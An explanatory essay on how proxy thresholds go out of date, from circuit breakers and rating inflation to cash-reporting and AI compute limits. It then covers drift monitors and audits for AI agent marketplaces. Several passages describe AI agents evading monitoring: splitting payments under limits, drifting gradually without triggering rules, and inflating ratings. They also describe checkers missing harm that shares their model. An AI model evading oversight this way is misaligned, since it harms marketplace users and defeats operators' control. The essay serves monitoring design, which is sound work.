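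The limits were tight for a market as volatile as China's. In 2015, the CSI 300's daily moves had a standard deviation of roughly 2.5%, so a 5% fall was only two standard deviations. The first market-wide limit in the US is 7%, and the S&P 500's daily moves that year had a standard deviation of about 1%. China's two limits were also close together. After a first halt at 7%, the US market doesn't halt again until its fall reaches 13%. Chinese traders who came back after the first halt knew that a further fall of two points would leave them unable to sell until the next day.

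This gave them a reason to sell before others did. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to move faster as it nears the limit. The timing is consistent with the effect, since on both days the index reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading reopening. The regulator cited a magnet effect when it suspended the rule, but denied that the breaker was the main cause of the fall. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) derives the effect from a model of rational investors. In the model, volatility rises sharply as the price approaches the limit, which makes a halt more likely, and the paper's market data support this prediction.

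But two days are very little evidence, and investors had other reasons to sell, since the yuan was weakening and a temporary ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. After the breaker was removed, the CSI 300 still fell by about 5% on 11 January and 6% on 26 January. The US market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group that reviewed the halts concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. A magnet effect may therefore depend on the breaker's design, above all on how soon the next limit follows and how costly it is to be unable to trade once that limit is reached.

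To distinguish a rush to sell before a halt from an ordinary fall, researchers would need to compare how fast prices drop at the same distance from the previous close with and without a breaker. A marketplace operator could run that comparison in simulation. If agents know that trading will stop when total losses reach a limit, they may hurry to withdraw deposits or complete risky deals as losses approach it. Software can react faster than human traders, and agents built on the same model may all react at the same moment. This is one argument for the hidden trigger conditions that Tomašev and colleagues favour, although agents could still learn a hidden limit from past halts. The Chinese case resembles an agent economy more closely than the US price bands do, because the traders were reacting to the threshold itself.

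### When almost everyone has five stars

The most detailed record of a reputation signal losing its meaning comes from an online labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. After each contract, the employer gives the worker one to five stars, and the platform shows the worker's average to future employers. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% in 2007 to 85% in 2016, and the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85. A four-star cut-off was above the average at first, but from 2014 to 2016 fewer than 9% of ratings were four stars or lower.

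Ratings would also rise if the work got better, perhaps because bad workers left or the platform improved its search tools. Filippas and colleagues therefore looked for other measures of employer satisfaction. For ten months, the platform also asked employers a private question, such as whether they would hire the same person again, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. Over that period, private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose slightly, which is hard to explain by better work.

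The private answers also show that a threshold on public ratings had become a poor way to detect bad cases. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again. If those count as the bad cases, the published distributions imply that flagging every public rating below four stars would have had a detection rate of about 49% and a false alarm rate under 1%.

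To study a longer period, Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from the wording of early reviews, then applied it to later ones. Between early 2006 and early 2016, the average rating rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86. From the wording of the 2016 reviews, the model predicted an average of 4.25 stars. They attribute the remaining 0.61 stars, or 68% of the rise, to inflation. This estimate would be too low if the comments had also become more flattering.

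A simpler check, which needs no model, is to compare ratings from employers who described work the same way. Those who called it "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Ratings rose among both newcomers and experienced users, so a change in who used the platform probably doesn't explain the rise. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the research, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise to lower standards.

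Their explanation is that a bad rating also costs the person who gives it. The worker may complain or refuse future jobs, and the employer may simply not want to damage somebody's livelihood. In their model, an employer with a bad experience reports it honestly only if

b > c × Δw,

where b is the benefit of telling the truth, Δw is the pay a worker loses through a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss that rebounds on the employer.

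Filippas and colleagues' model explains high ratings better than it explains rising ones. They argue that as good ratings become normal, a mediocre rating hurts a worker more, which pushes ratings up further. But in the basic version of the model, which has only good and bad ratings, a bad rating hurts less as fewer employers rate honestly. Suppose half the workers succeed in 80% of jobs and half in 20%, and pay equals expected success. A bad rating then costs a worker 0.36 units if every employer is honest and 0.18 if none is, because a good rating has become less informative. The argument works only for a scale with several steps, on which four stars can change from a good rating to a bad one.

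A change to the platform provides better evidence for the cause. In March 2015, the platform began publishing averages of the private scores, updating them only after five new scores arrived so that workers could not tell who had given which score. The private scores immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Anonymity should have removed most of the fear of retaliation, so employers apparently also inflated scores because they did not want to hurt workers. However, some workers may have asked for better scores once the scores mattered.

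The signal was fairly reliable until people used it to make decisions, as Goodhart's law predicts. Distorting it did not require fake jobs or bought reviews. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces the researchers had data on: a rival labour market, a home-sharing site, a rental market and a local services platform.

Raising the cut-off works poorly when 85% of ratings are already at the maximum, and it can make small differences decisive. Quartz's *good luck leaving your uber driver less than five stars* reports that scores only slightly below perfect could put drivers' status on the platform at risk. Changing the scale has worked better, at least for a while. In an experiment on one labour platform, 80.6% of freelancers received the highest star rating, but fewer than 36% received the highest verbal description when employers chose among phrases instead. The verbal ratings did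 not inflate during the test, whereas ratings on an earlier star scale on the same platform had risen by about 0.3 stars over a similar period.

An agent marketplace with public mutual ratings has the same structure. An AI buyer may avoid giving a bad rating because its owner may need the supplier again, even if the AI feels no guilt, and models trained to be agreeable may rate generously from the start. It is uncertain how strong these pressures would be, but an operator could measure them in the same way, by asking a random sample of buyers for a confidential score and checking whether it diverges from the public one. The operator would have to keep the confidential score out of every freeze and admission decision.

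### Ten thousand dollars since 1972

American banks, casinos and other financial firms must report every customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Large cash transactions are a proxy signal for money laundering and tax evasion. The Treasury chose the limit in a 1972 regulation and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?*, $10,000 was more than a typical household earned in a year at the time.

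*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, calculates that the limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept pace with prices. Firms filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. The table applies GAO's estimated reductions to the 2023 total.

| Limit | Reports in 2023 |
|---|---|
| $10,000 (actual) | 20.9 million |
| $20,000 | about 7.3 million |
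| Adjusted for inflation | at most 2.1 million |

Inflation raises the dollar value of ordinary transactions, much as harmless agents' scores rise in the two-curve example. The number of reports also changed because Congress and the Treasury extended the reporting duty to more kinds of firm, software got better at adding up a customer's transactions, and many people switched from cash to cards. GAO therefore says only that inflation may have contributed to the growth in reports.

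In 2023, law enforcement agencies opened fewer than 3% of the reports filed over the previous ten years. They opened 3.4% of reports above $50,000 and 2.2% of smaller ones. Because this difference is small, the amount of cash is a weak guide to which reports are useful, and a higher limit would remove many reports that are nearly as likely to be opened as those it kept. GAO recommends reducing the number of unused reports but leaves open whether to raise the limit or add exemptions.

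Investigators mostly oppose a higher limit. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76% of agencies thought it would harm their work. IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) shows that in 46% of the criminal investigations the tax authority opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had at least one cash report below $20,000. This figure does not show how many cases a $20,000 limit would have prevented, because many of those subjects may also have had larger reports, and investigators may have found the small ones only after opening the case. The same document shows that 11.7% of investigations began with a report from a financial firm and that 9.2% of those began with a cash report, so cash reports started about 1% of all investigations. They seem to be used mainly as evidence in cases that began some other way.

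Some customers split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 threshold. This is a crime called structuring, and firms must report it when they suspect it, so evasion became a second signal. Firms filed more than 500,000 such reports in 2023. Since 1987 they have also had to add together a customer's same-day transactions, which makes simple splitting less effective. Officials told GAO that raising the threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it. The second signal also produces false alarms, since some customers, according to bank staff, split deposits only to avoid giving personal details.

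An operator of an agent marketplace could similarly add up payments across all of one owner's agents and look for clusters just below a limit. Splitting payments would be much easier for software than for a person carrying cash to several branches, so the operator would depend heavily on knowing which agents share an owner.

The Treasury has always been able to change the limit because Congress never wrote a figure into the law. A 2020 act ordered it to review the limit and report by January 2022. In December 2024, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, was still promising to address GAO's recommendations in the reviews the act required. A Senate bill from October 2025 would raise the limit to $30,000 and, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025), adjust it for inflation every five years.

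Pressure to change the reporting limits grew during 2026. In June, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) called them outdated in a letter to FinCEN. In July, the bureau's director said officials might raise them (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*), but a related rule proposal did not include the change. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher limits that would account for how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS, 2026, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*).

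In the same month, the limit went down for some firms. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order requiring certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Both changes would make sense if harmful transactions are rarer among longstanding customers and more common at border businesses, since the best limit depends on the base rate.

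### A limit that moves every year

In US merger law, the size limit for reporting deals adjusts by formula. Companies must notify the antitrust authorities before large mergers so that officials can examine the deals before they close. The law uses a deal's size as a proxy for its possible harm to competition. The original limit, set in the 1970s, was $15 million. Congress raised it to $50 million from February 2001 and ordered yearly adjustments from 2005. The limit in 2026 is $133.9 million.

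Merger notifications fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in 2002. The end of the dot-com boom explains some of this fall, but the higher limit also exempted many deals, including harmful ones. Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that mergers between competitors increased among the newly exempt deals. Correcting a threshold after a long delay changes the rule suddenly, and companies respond to the change.

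The yearly changes since then have been small and predictable, and nobody has to win a political argument to make them. But the formula follows the growth of the whole economy instead of prices. Adjusting for consumer prices alone would have raised the $50 million limit to somewhat under $90 million by 2026. The actual limit has risen by about half in real terms, so companies may no longer have to report a merger that they would have had to report in 2005. Whether this is a fault depends on whether harm grows with a deal's absolute size or with its share of the economy.

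Indexing also doesn't remove the incentive to stay under the limit, so deals cluster just below the new limit after each year's adjustment. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found about 40% more deals than expected just below the limit. The contract terms of these deals tended to give the parties more freedom to assign a low value. Share prices and profit margins later rose at the buyers and their competitors, which suggests that some of the hidden mergers reduced competition.

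An operator could index AI agents' spending limit to the average payment on the marketplace. This would work if payments grew because prices rose or ordinary jobs grew. If they grew because more agents were laundering money, indexing would raise the limit when it should stay the same. The safest index is a quantity that tracks only harmless change and that the governed agents can't influence.

### Training compute as a legal limit

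Laws on advanced AI set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having high-impact capabilities, and therefore as posing systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

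Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is a proxy for the harm it could cause. Lawmakers set compute thresholds at round numbers near the scale of the largest models of the time. No one calibrated these thresholds against harm, the way an operator might calibrate a false alarm rate, because there was no set of past models with known harms.

Better algorithms weaken the link between training compute and capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated, from models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate it falls tenfold in 27 months, so an ability that took 10^25 operations when the EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 would take about 10^24 in late 2026. The estimate's uncertainty range, 5 to 14 months per halving, implies a reduction of between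 4 and 40 times over the same period. This is concept shift, because models with the same training compute become more capable, and possibly more dangerous.

Distillation weakens the link further. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up some of the large one's abilities with a fraction of the computing. The EU act's preamble says that developers should count the computing used to generate synthetic training data. But generating that data takes far less computing than training the large model did, so a distilled model can stay well below the limit if the count leaves out the large model's training.

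Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute when it runs. The model may reason for longer before it answers, or produce many answers and select the best. An early example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a version of DeepSeek's V3 model trained to reason at length, and DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well on reasoning tests as OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models. DeepSeek had trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion units of text. This took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU limit, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each unit of text.

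Compute at the time of use matters even more for groups of agents. A thousand copies of a model that divide up a task may achieve what one copy can't, but the training compute is the same however many copies run. A marketplace could consist entirely of models below both legal limits.

Larger budgets bring more models above the limits. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% intervals). The forecast extrapolates past spending and training patterns, so the counts would be lower if compute shifted from training to use.

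Lawmakers would have to lower the limit as algorithms improve to keep covering every model with a certain ability, but raise it as budgets grow to keep the number of regulated models manageable. Kumar and Manning also consider a relative limit that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would add a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But this limit is indexed to the frontier, so it has the same weakness as the merger formula. A model dangerous enough to regulate one year would later fall outside the limit without having become any safer. A relative limit suits a regulator who worries mainly about abilities that no earlier model had.

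Defenders of compute limits accept most of these criticisms. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer examination. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it more easily than claims about a model's abilities. Tests of the finished model would then determine which precautions it needs, so a model flagged by mistake would undergo an unnecessary evaluation but would not be banned.

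Using the limits as a first filter addresses the complaint that they cover harmless models more effectively than the complaint that they miss dangerous ones. A second check can clear a harmless model that the filter flagged, but a dangerous model that falls below the limit never gets one. Better algorithms, distillation and computing at the time of use all produce misses of this kind. A first filter should therefore have a low limit, as the formula for the lowest-cost threshold implies when a false alarm does little harm and a miss does a lot.

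The EU act partly provides for both errors. A developer above the limit can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. In doing so, the Commission can consider factors such as the model's test results, number of users and access to tools. SB 53 defines frontier models by compute alone and allows neither.

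Companies may also arrange their activities to avoid the limits. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, asserts that firms split up AI systems and rearrange decisions to avoid legal categories, but the paper's data are about engineering students. The cluster of mergers below the notification limit is better evidence that companies avoid limits when they know the limit and partly control the measured quantity. A developer has considerable control over training compute and can shift spending from training models to running them for sound commercial reasons, so a regulator would find it hard to prove evasion.

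In late 2026 the EU limit is 10^25 and California's is 10^26. The European Commission can change the EU limit or add other indicators through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they extend the period. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for such changes. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The legislature would have to pass a new law to change the limit.

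## Can anyone tell that a threshold is out of date before harm is done?

An operator can sometimes tell from the proxy signals that a threshold is out of date. But no analysis of those signals can detect certain kinds of drift, however much data the operator collects.

### Two markets with the same scores

In the marketplace from the first section, the operator flags 650 of 10,000 interactions. A second, hypothetical market produces the same scores in the same order. The only difference is that, after a model update, agents leak the client's data in 3% of the jobs that would otherwise have been harmless. The score doesn't measure leaks, so they are equally common at every score.

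| | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, harmful | 160 | 175 |
| Flagged, harmless | 490 | 475 |
| Not flagged, harmful | 40 | 319 |
| Not flagged, harmless | 9,310 | 9,031 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 35% |

Any drift alarm that uses only the scores is a rule that turns a list of scores into "alarm" or "no alarm". Both markets produce the same lists with the same probabilities, so the alarm is equally likely to go off in either. A rule with a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first market therefore has only a 5% chance of a correct alarm in the second. This is true of every such rule, so a cleverer algorithm would not help.

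Another signal, such as a log of the agents' outgoing connections, could distinguish these two markets. But the same argument then applies to some other harm that the longer list of signals doesn't reflect. Agents that respond to the rule, or their owners, have a reason to look for such harms.

*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves a related result for enforcement rules that react only to forbidden actions. An agent can move gradually from its behaviour at admission to a very different mix of permitted actions without triggering the rule. The paper illustrates this with a 300-step simulation of an agent with six tools, ranging from safe reading to risky execution. A second signal does help in this case, because a monitor can detect the change by comparing the agent's mix of tools with the mix at admission.

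### What tests on signals can detect

Comparing two mixes requires a measure of how far apart they are. Agent monitors often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compare distributions P and Q, first average them to get M, then calculate

½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and highest when they don't overlap. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1. Suppose an AI judge used to approve half of the work it graded and now approves 90%. M then has 70% approvals, and the divergence is 0.15.

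It is hard to know whether a divergence of 0.15 is large. According to the documentation of DataEval, a toolkit for checking datasets, a similar measure has no principled level at which it becomes too high, and small samples can bias it. In the two-curve example, the half-unit rise in harmless agents' scores produces a divergence of only 0.044 but multiplies false alarms by 2.5.

A two-sample test estimates how large a difference between the old and new scores chance alone would produce. One version pools the scores, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and measures the difference between the groups. After a thousand repetitions, the operator checks whether the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

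Such tests detect drift that causes false alarms much sooner than drift that causes misses. Suppose one agent in ten is harmful and the test compares average scores. An 80% chance of detecting the half-unit rise in harmless scores requires about 110 old scores and 110 new ones. If harmful agents' mean score instead falls from 2.5 to 1.5, which cuts detection of harmful agents from 80% to 44%, the same chance requires about 2,200 of each, because only a tenth of the agents have changed.

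With very large samples, the tests also detect changes too small to matter. Given 100,000 scores in each group, the same test would usually detect a rise of 0.016 in everyone's score, which increases the false alarm rate only from 5% to about 5.2%.

Even a large change in the signals may be harmless. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's recent actions with those from a calibration session. The paper notes that if tasks change over weeks or months, the monitor may raise an alarm about an agent that is still behaving well. A test on signals can show that the tuning data no longer represent the market, but someone still has to check whether harm has increased.

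### An alarm that goes off nine times out of ten

A drift alarm also has a threshold, and operators can set it wrongly too. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, want to detect changes in how an agent reasons. Their example is a lending agent that keeps approving 73% of applications, but for different reasons, which new applicants could exploit. Their monitor converts the agent's written reasoning in each run into a list of 128 numbers. It averages these lists over 500 validated runs and over the latest 100 runs, then measures the angle between the two averages.

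The averages differ slightly by chance even if the agent hasn't changed, so the operator needs to know how much difference to expect. A common shortcut is to split the 500 validated runs into random halves many times, measure the difference between the halves, and set the limit at the value that only 5% of splits exceed. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, this limit flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

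The shortcut fails because it compares samples of the wrong size. Averages over fewer runs are noisier, and the expected drift score between averages of n and m runs is proportional to 1/n + 1/m. That sum is 0.008 for two halves of 250 runs and 0.012, or 50% more, for 500 validated runs and 100 recent ones.

A 50% difference has such a large effect because the score adds up noise from 128 numbers, so the total varies little from one comparison to the next. By a rough calculation, the 5% limit is only about 21% above the average score for two halves. An unchanged agent's score is typically 50% above that average, so it would exceed the limit about 94% of the time, close to the simulated result.

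The repair, called a matched bootstrap, imitates the real comparison. The operator draws 500 runs at random from the validated ones, allowing repeats, and averages them, then averages a separate draw of 100 runs from the same set. The operator records the difference between the two averages, repeats the procedure 1,000 times, and sets the limit at the value that 5% of the differences exceed.

Mismatched samples can also make an alarm too lax. For low-risk agents with only 50 validated runs, each half contained 25 runs, so comparing the halves was noisier than the real comparison. This set the limit at 0.126 instead of about 0.052, and one agent with substantial drift received only a mild warning.

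With matched limits, the monitor flagged all seven drifted agents and none of the ten unchanged ones. This result is weaker than it looks because ten unchanged agents would all pass about 55% of the time at the false alarm rates Narayanan and Nagaraj chose, which range from 1% to 10% depending on the agent's risk tier. The reasoning data were also artificial, and the drift exceeded the limits by a factor of 3 to 8. Narayanan and Nagaraj also note that the bootstrap treats runs as independent, so its limit may again be too tight if real runs close together in time resemble each other.

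### An alarm that may never go off

*Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software for running teams of AI agents. AI judges grade the teams' work, and the software suspends a judge if the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its current and original scores exceeds 0.877. The paper does not specify the base of the logarithm. The divergence can exceed this threshold with base 2, but not with natural logarithms, where its maximum is about 0.693.

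When two distributions don't overlap, M at each point is half of whichever distribution is nonzero there, so every ratio in the formula is 2 and the divergence reaches its maximum, log 2. That maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms but 0.693 with natural logarithms, the default in most programming languages, so no judge could reach 0.877 using natural logarithms.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts*, the supposed source of the limit, uses base 2, so the limit may be reachable. It would still be far too high to be useful. If a judge went from approving half of all work to approving everything, the divergence would be 0.31. For bell-shaped scores, the average would have to move by about 3.7 standard deviations for the divergence to reach 0.877. If harmless agents' risk scores rose that much in the two-curve example, the fixed threshold would flag 98% of those agents before this alarm went off.

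The figure may never have been a limit on divergence. The Qualixar paper calls it Θ, but in Bhardwaj's earlier paper Θ is a reliability index that combines compliance, low drift, recovery from violations and resistance to stress. Higher values are better, and models under full contracts scored between about 0.88 and 0.97. The highest drift score in that paper's extended sessions was 0.264. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) again defines Θ as a reliability index. Somebody probably mistook the reliability score for a drift limit when moving it between systems.

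An operator could easily overlook this error, because an alarm that can't go off is as silent as a working alarm in a market without drift. Two checks would expose both this error and the mismatched samples. The operator can run the alarm many times on unchanged data to count false alarms, then run it on data shifted by the smallest amount that would matter to see whether it goes off.

### Checking every day

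If an operator runs a correctly calibrated 5% test every day on a market that hasn't changed, it will produce an average of 18 false alarms a year. If the checks are independent, the first false alarm is more likely than not to come within two weeks. A stricter daily limit would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss a small shift that lasted for months, because each check leaves out the evidence from earlier days.

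The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence forward. Let x be today's average score, measured in standard deviations above its normal level. The operator updates a running total S:

new S = max(0, old S + x − k).

The allowance k is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. Suppose k is 0.5 and x is 0.2, 1.3, 0.9, −0.4 and 1.6 on five successive days. S is then 0, 0.8, 1.2, 0.3 and 1.4. S keeps returning to zero under ordinary fluctuations, but a lasting rise in x pushes it up until it crosses a limit.

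With a limit of 5, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 930 days in an unchanged market. If the daily average rises by one standard deviation, CUSUM detects the change after about 10 days. Checking each day's value on its own, with a limit set to give false alarms equally rarely, would take about 52 days on average. But an operator who ran a separate CUSUM for each of 50 agents would get a false alarm about every 19 days.

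### Betting against "no change"

CUSUM makes false alarms rare, but one will eventually occur if monitoring continues long enough. Betting-style tests limit the chance that a false alarm ever occurs.

For simplicity, suppose that all agents are harmless and the operator knows their old median score. The operator starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that each new score will be above the median. A win multiplies the money by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, wins and losses are equally likely, so the bet is fair. In 1939, the mathematician Jean Ville proved that someone who makes only fair bets, without going into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 times the starting sum. If nothing has changed, an alarm set to go off at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of going off, however long the operator watches.

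After the half-unit rise, 69% of scores are above the old median, and the dollar typically grows to $20 within about 40 scores. But if 100 scores arrive before the rise, the operator typically has a small fraction of a cent left by then and needs about 160 more scores to detect it.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) solves this by holding money back for later bets. Half the dollar goes on a bet that starts with the first case, a sixth on one that starts with the second, a twelfth on one that starts with the third, and so on. A bet that starts with the thousandth case gets about a millionth of a dollar, so it must grow 20-million-fold to reach $20. Because winnings compound, that growth would take only roughly 230 scores in the median example.

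Farran's PITMonitor bets that the calibration of a model's forecasts has changed, which can happen even when their accuracy stays the same. For each case, it records where the outcome fell within the forecast, for instance at the 90th percentile, and ranks that position among all earlier ones. Every rank is equally likely until calibration changes, after which some ranks become more common and the monitor learns to bet on them.

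Farran tested it on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 cases before the drift and 2,500 after. The table compares it with ADWIN, an older detector that adjusts how much recent data it examines. Each delay is an average, counted in cases.

| | False drift alarms | Delay, abrupt drift | Delay, gradual drift | Delay, spreading local drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
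| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |

PITMonitor detected the drift in 96.2% of streams and ADWIN in 99.1%. The remaining 3.8% and 0.9% match their false alarm rates, so apparently each detector missed a drift only when it had already stopped at a false alarm. ADWIN was better on every measure, but it has no guarantee for an unlimited stream, and its 0.9% false alarm rate applies only to 2,500 unchanged cases. Four other detectors, run with their default settings, raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams. One of them, Page-Hinkley, is closely related to CUSUM, which shows how strongly the results depend on the choice of limit.

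PITMonitor's guarantee assumes that cases are independent and follow one distribution until the drift begins. It can also raise an alarm when calibration improves. Other betting-style tests require weaker assumptions. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj use one to certify that a pipeline of agents is reliable, without assuming that the agents fail independently. In their experiments, the test wrongly certified an unreliable pipeline at most 4.7% of the time.

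### Watching the loss

An operator mainly wants to know whether the threshold has started to cause more harm. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace the standard method to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022). This method tracks the average loss and ignores changes that leave the loss within an agreed tolerance.

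Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 1, a false alarm as 0.2 and a correct decision as 0. The average loss per interaction is then 0.014 in the first of the two markets above and 0.041 in the second. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method calculates an upper bound on the old loss from the tuning data and a lower bound on the average loss since the threshold came into use. The lower bound has a margin wide enough to hold at all times simultaneously. The method warns that the threshold is out of date when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The chance that it ever gives this warning wrongly is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities.

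Both margins matter when harm is rare. With 10,000 investigated interactions and a 2.5% error probability, the simplest formula (Hoeffding's inequality) adds about 0.014 to the old loss, doubling it. Zhang and colleagues instead use a betting-based bound for this step.

Averaging over the whole period also makes the method slow to detect a late change. Suppose the loss stays at 0.014 for 300 days and then triples to 0.041, and the operator tolerates an increase of 0.01. Even if the operator knew the loss exactly, the average would take another 170 days to pass the limit. Restarting the average every few months would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

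### Outcomes that nobody sees

Monitoring the loss requires labels, which record the true outcomes of cases. Operators usually have labels only for a biased selection of cases. An operator who investigates only flagged interactions would find harm in 25% of them in the first market and 27% in the second, and would not see that misses had increased eightfold.

Acting on a threshold can also prevent the outcome that would show whether the threshold was right. An operator who freezes an agent can't observe what it would have done next, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. To measure false alarms, the operator may have to let a few randomly chosen flagged agents continue under close supervision.

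Random audits, which select interactions regardless of score, fill the first gap and would quickly distinguish the two markets. In a sample of 500 unflagged interactions, auditors would expect to find about 2 harmful ones in the first market and 17 in the second.

Measuring the miss rate precisely is much more expensive. At a 1% base rate, 1,000 random audits find about ten harmful cases. If the threshold misses 20% of harmful cases, the estimate from those ten has a standard error of

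√(0.2 × 0.8 / 10) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points. Even a doubling of the miss rate to 40% could go unnoticed. Auditors would then expect to find four misses among ten harmful cases instead of two, but four or more would turn up 12% of the time at the old rate anyway. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 6,400 audits. If each investigation took two hours, that would be more than six years of work for one person.

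Auditing more cases just below the threshold makes each audit more productive. In the two-curve example, 84% of missed harmful agents score within one unit of the threshold, compared with 21% of harmless agents. An audit there is almost four times as likely to find a miss as an audit of a random unflagged agent. The operator has to correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each case by one divided by its chance of selection. Concentrating audits near the threshold works well only while the score remains informative. Data leaks that are equally common at every score would mostly lie outside the heavily audited band, so some audits should always cover the whole range.

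### Stretching a few audits

Human audits are expensive, but an AI checker can examine every interaction cheaply. Its verdicts are less reliable, so prediction-powered methods use the human audits to correct them. For each period, Zhang and colleagues estimate the loss as

audited loss + η × (predicted loss on unaudited cases − predicted loss on audited cases).

The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the checker. At zero, the method uses only the audits.

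Suppose auditors find harm in 11 of 500 randomly chosen interactions, or 2.2%. The checker marks 3.2% of those 500 as harmful but only 3.0% of 10,000 others, so the audited sample seems slightly riskier than the market as a whole. With η at 0.57, correcting for this lowers the estimate from 2.2% to 2.1%.

The main benefit is a smaller margin of error. If the true harm rate is 2%, 500 audits alone give a standard error of 0.63 percentage points. Suppose the checker catches 90% of harmful interactions and wrongly flags about 1.2% of harmless ones. With η at 0.57, roughly the best value in this case, the standard error falls to 0.44 points, about the same as doubling the number of audits. With η at 1, it falls only to 0.55 points.

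A poor checker saves less work but doesn't bias the estimate, because any systematic error appears equally in both predicted losses and cancels out. Zhang and colleagues prove that their monitor keeps Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee against false alarms without assuming anything about the checker's accuracy. In their tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications, the monitor was more accurate and faster than the existing methods they compared it with.

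The guarantee needs some true labels in every period, and the audited and unaudited cases have to be random samples from the same population. If auditors choose cases that look suspicious, the errors no longer cancel. The operator also has to set η before seeing the period's data. Methods that use no labels depend on the deployed model being well calibrated, which Zhang and colleagues say is difficult to verify. Drift can break that calibration, and by the two-markets argument, signals alone can't confirm that the model is still calibrated.

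A checker reduces the need for human audits least when it can't detect the new harm. If it overlooks data leaks, its predictions stay the same after the leaks begin, and all evidence of the change comes from the audits. A checker is more likely to miss the harm if it runs on the same model as the agents. In a preregistered experiment with 18,000 tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues had pairs of agents work in sequence. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Part of this overlap may come from errors passed from the first agent to the second, but giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures.

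### How much harm comes first

An audit can only find harm that has already happened. How much harm accumulates before audits raise an alarm depends on how many interactions the operator audits and how long each audit takes.

Suppose agents complete 1,000 unflagged interactions a day and the first market suddenly turns into the second. The share of unflagged interactions that do harm rises from 0.4% to 3.4%, or about 34 a day. A betting-style test with well-chosen bets would need around 90 audits to detect this. An operator who audits 1% of unflagged interactions would take nine days to select 90, and about 300 harmful ones would go through in that time. Auditing 10% would reduce this to about 30.

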